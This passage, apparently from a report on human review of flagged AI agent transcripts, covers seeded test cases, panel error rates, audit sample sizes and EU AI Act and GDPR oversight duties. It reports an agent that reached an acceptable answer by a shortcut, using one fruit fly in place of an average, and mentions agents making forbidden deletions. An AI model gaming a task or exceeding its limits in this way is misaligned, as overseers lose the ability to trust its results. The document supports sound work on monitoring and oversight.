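To make a seeded case, researchers take a finished run and change one passage, so that the same flagged action is allowed in one version and forbidden in the other. In the folder case, they would delete the ban at step 57 from one copy. They would also have to rewrite that copy's apology at step 230, which makes no sense without the ban. Before using the cases, they should ask someone to try to pick out the edited transcripts, because a clumsy edit would give away the answer.

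A program would then randomly assign each reviewer a window for each case. No reviewer should see both versions of a run, or the same run through two windows. Reviewers would record their verdict, the passage that decided it, their confidence and the time they took. The passage is needed to check whether a reviewer who correctly blamed an agent did so for the right reason or only by luck.

The test cases should cover more than forbidden deletions. Some should leave out the passage a reviewer needs to decide, so that the right answer is "not enough to judge". In others, the agent should get a good result by a bad method. Data & Society describes an agent that had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies but used a single fly to represent them all. The answer happened to fall within the permitted margin, and the researchers found the fault only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

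The experiment would be affordable for a large developer. Researchers need about 200 verdicts on guilty agents for each window to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if reviewers clear 20% of guilty agents with one window and 10% with another. With as many verdicts on innocent agents, and the reading times in the cost table, reviewers would need about 1,270 hours to cover all four windows. The real number would be higher because verdicts from the same reviewer or on the same run are not independent.

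A study in which half the agents are guilty would probably make reviewers more alert than they are at work, where most flags are false alarms. Researchers could check this by slipping a smaller number of seeded cases into an ordinary queue.

### Panels that read everything also make mistakes

Seeded cases contain only the faults that researchers thought of, so the experiment also needs real flagged cases. For those, the best available answer comes from a panel that reads the full record. The panel may be wrong too, and this risk of error rules out using a single full reader as the standard. With the error rates in the cost table, a packet reviewer and a lone full reader would disagree in roughly a third of cases if they made their mistakes independently. Most of the mistakes would be the full reader's, but researchers auditing the results would attribute them to the packet.

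Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote may not help. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing the deciding passage. A majority will notice it half the time, the same as a single reviewer, but at least one will notice it seven times out of eight. Reviewers should therefore read separately, list the passages they think matter, and exchange lists before voting.

Researchers can measure the panel's remaining errors by giving it seeded cases as well. For yes-or-no verdicts and independent mistakes, the calculation is:

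window's error rate = (disagreement with the panel − panel's error rate) ÷ (1 − 2 × panel's error rate)

If the panel gets 5% of seeded cases wrong and disagrees with packet reviewers in 12% of real ones, the packet reviewers' error rate is about 8%. A comparison between two windows is even more reliable, because under the same assumptions a 5% panel error rate shrinks the measured gap between them by a tenth but doesn't change which one comes out better.

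Shared mistakes are a harder problem because if the panel and the packet reviewer both overlook a limit, comparing their verdicts won't reveal the error. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, as with the model labels that Pilditch and colleagues collected. Seeded cases can expose shared mistakes about known faults. To help catch mistakes about unknown faults, a developer can include panel members with different backgrounds and ask one of them to argue against the emerging verdict, but some errors will remain.

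### Routine audits

After choosing a rule, the developer should keep checking it on real cases. Each audit gives a randomly chosen case to a panel that doesn't know the original verdict. To estimate a flip rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, the developer needs:

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 456 cases

At ten audits a week, that takes about 46 weeks. A developer can learn something sooner, because about 60 audited cases with no flips are enough to conclude, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 5%. If even one of those cases flips, the developer would have to keep auditing.

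Even 456 cases would contain only about 23 flips, too few to show whether the rule works equally well for deletions, payments and messages. Severe cases are rarer and need their own sample. The developer should also calculate rates separately for agents that reviewers cleared and agents they blamed.

Doubtful cases are also worth rechecking because they contain more mistakes than usual, but for the same reason, the error rate should be estimated only from randomly chosen cases. The software that Pilditch and colleagues built can send a label for rechecking when a model's confidence is low or its answers conflict, and it also makes random spot-checks.

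When a verdict flips, the auditors should record which passage caused it and why the packet lacked that passage. If several flips involve limits stated in project files, for example, the developer can include those files in every packet. It must then test the new rule on new cases, since the old ones prompted the change. A new model or tool is another reason to draw a fresh sample.

### What EU law requires

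The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk AI systems, a category that covers areas including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. It would probably include an agent that ranks job applicants, but not normally one that frees disk space.

Articles 12 and 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bear on the review of transcripts. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Mitchell and colleagues summarise this as requiring overseers to be able to spot anomalies, guard against relying too much on the system, interpret its output, and intervene or override it. They add that such frameworks contain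 little about whether people can realistically do all this.

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Those organisations must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Deleting every transcript after 30 days would therefore normally be too soon for such a system.

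Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and delayed them. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and to those built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Danish Standards also reports that work on the technical standards is still under way.

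None of the three articles specifies which steps a reviewer must read. A company could record every event, appoint a qualified reviewer and still show them a misleading excerpt.

Data protection law addresses the question more directly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. European data protection authorities explained in guidelines revised in 2018 that the rule still applies if a human makes only a token check. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A packet of transcript excerpts could meet that standard, since much of a long transcript is irrelevant to any one decision. In the credit example, though, a packet that left out the applicant's correction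 of a wrong income figure would not meet it.
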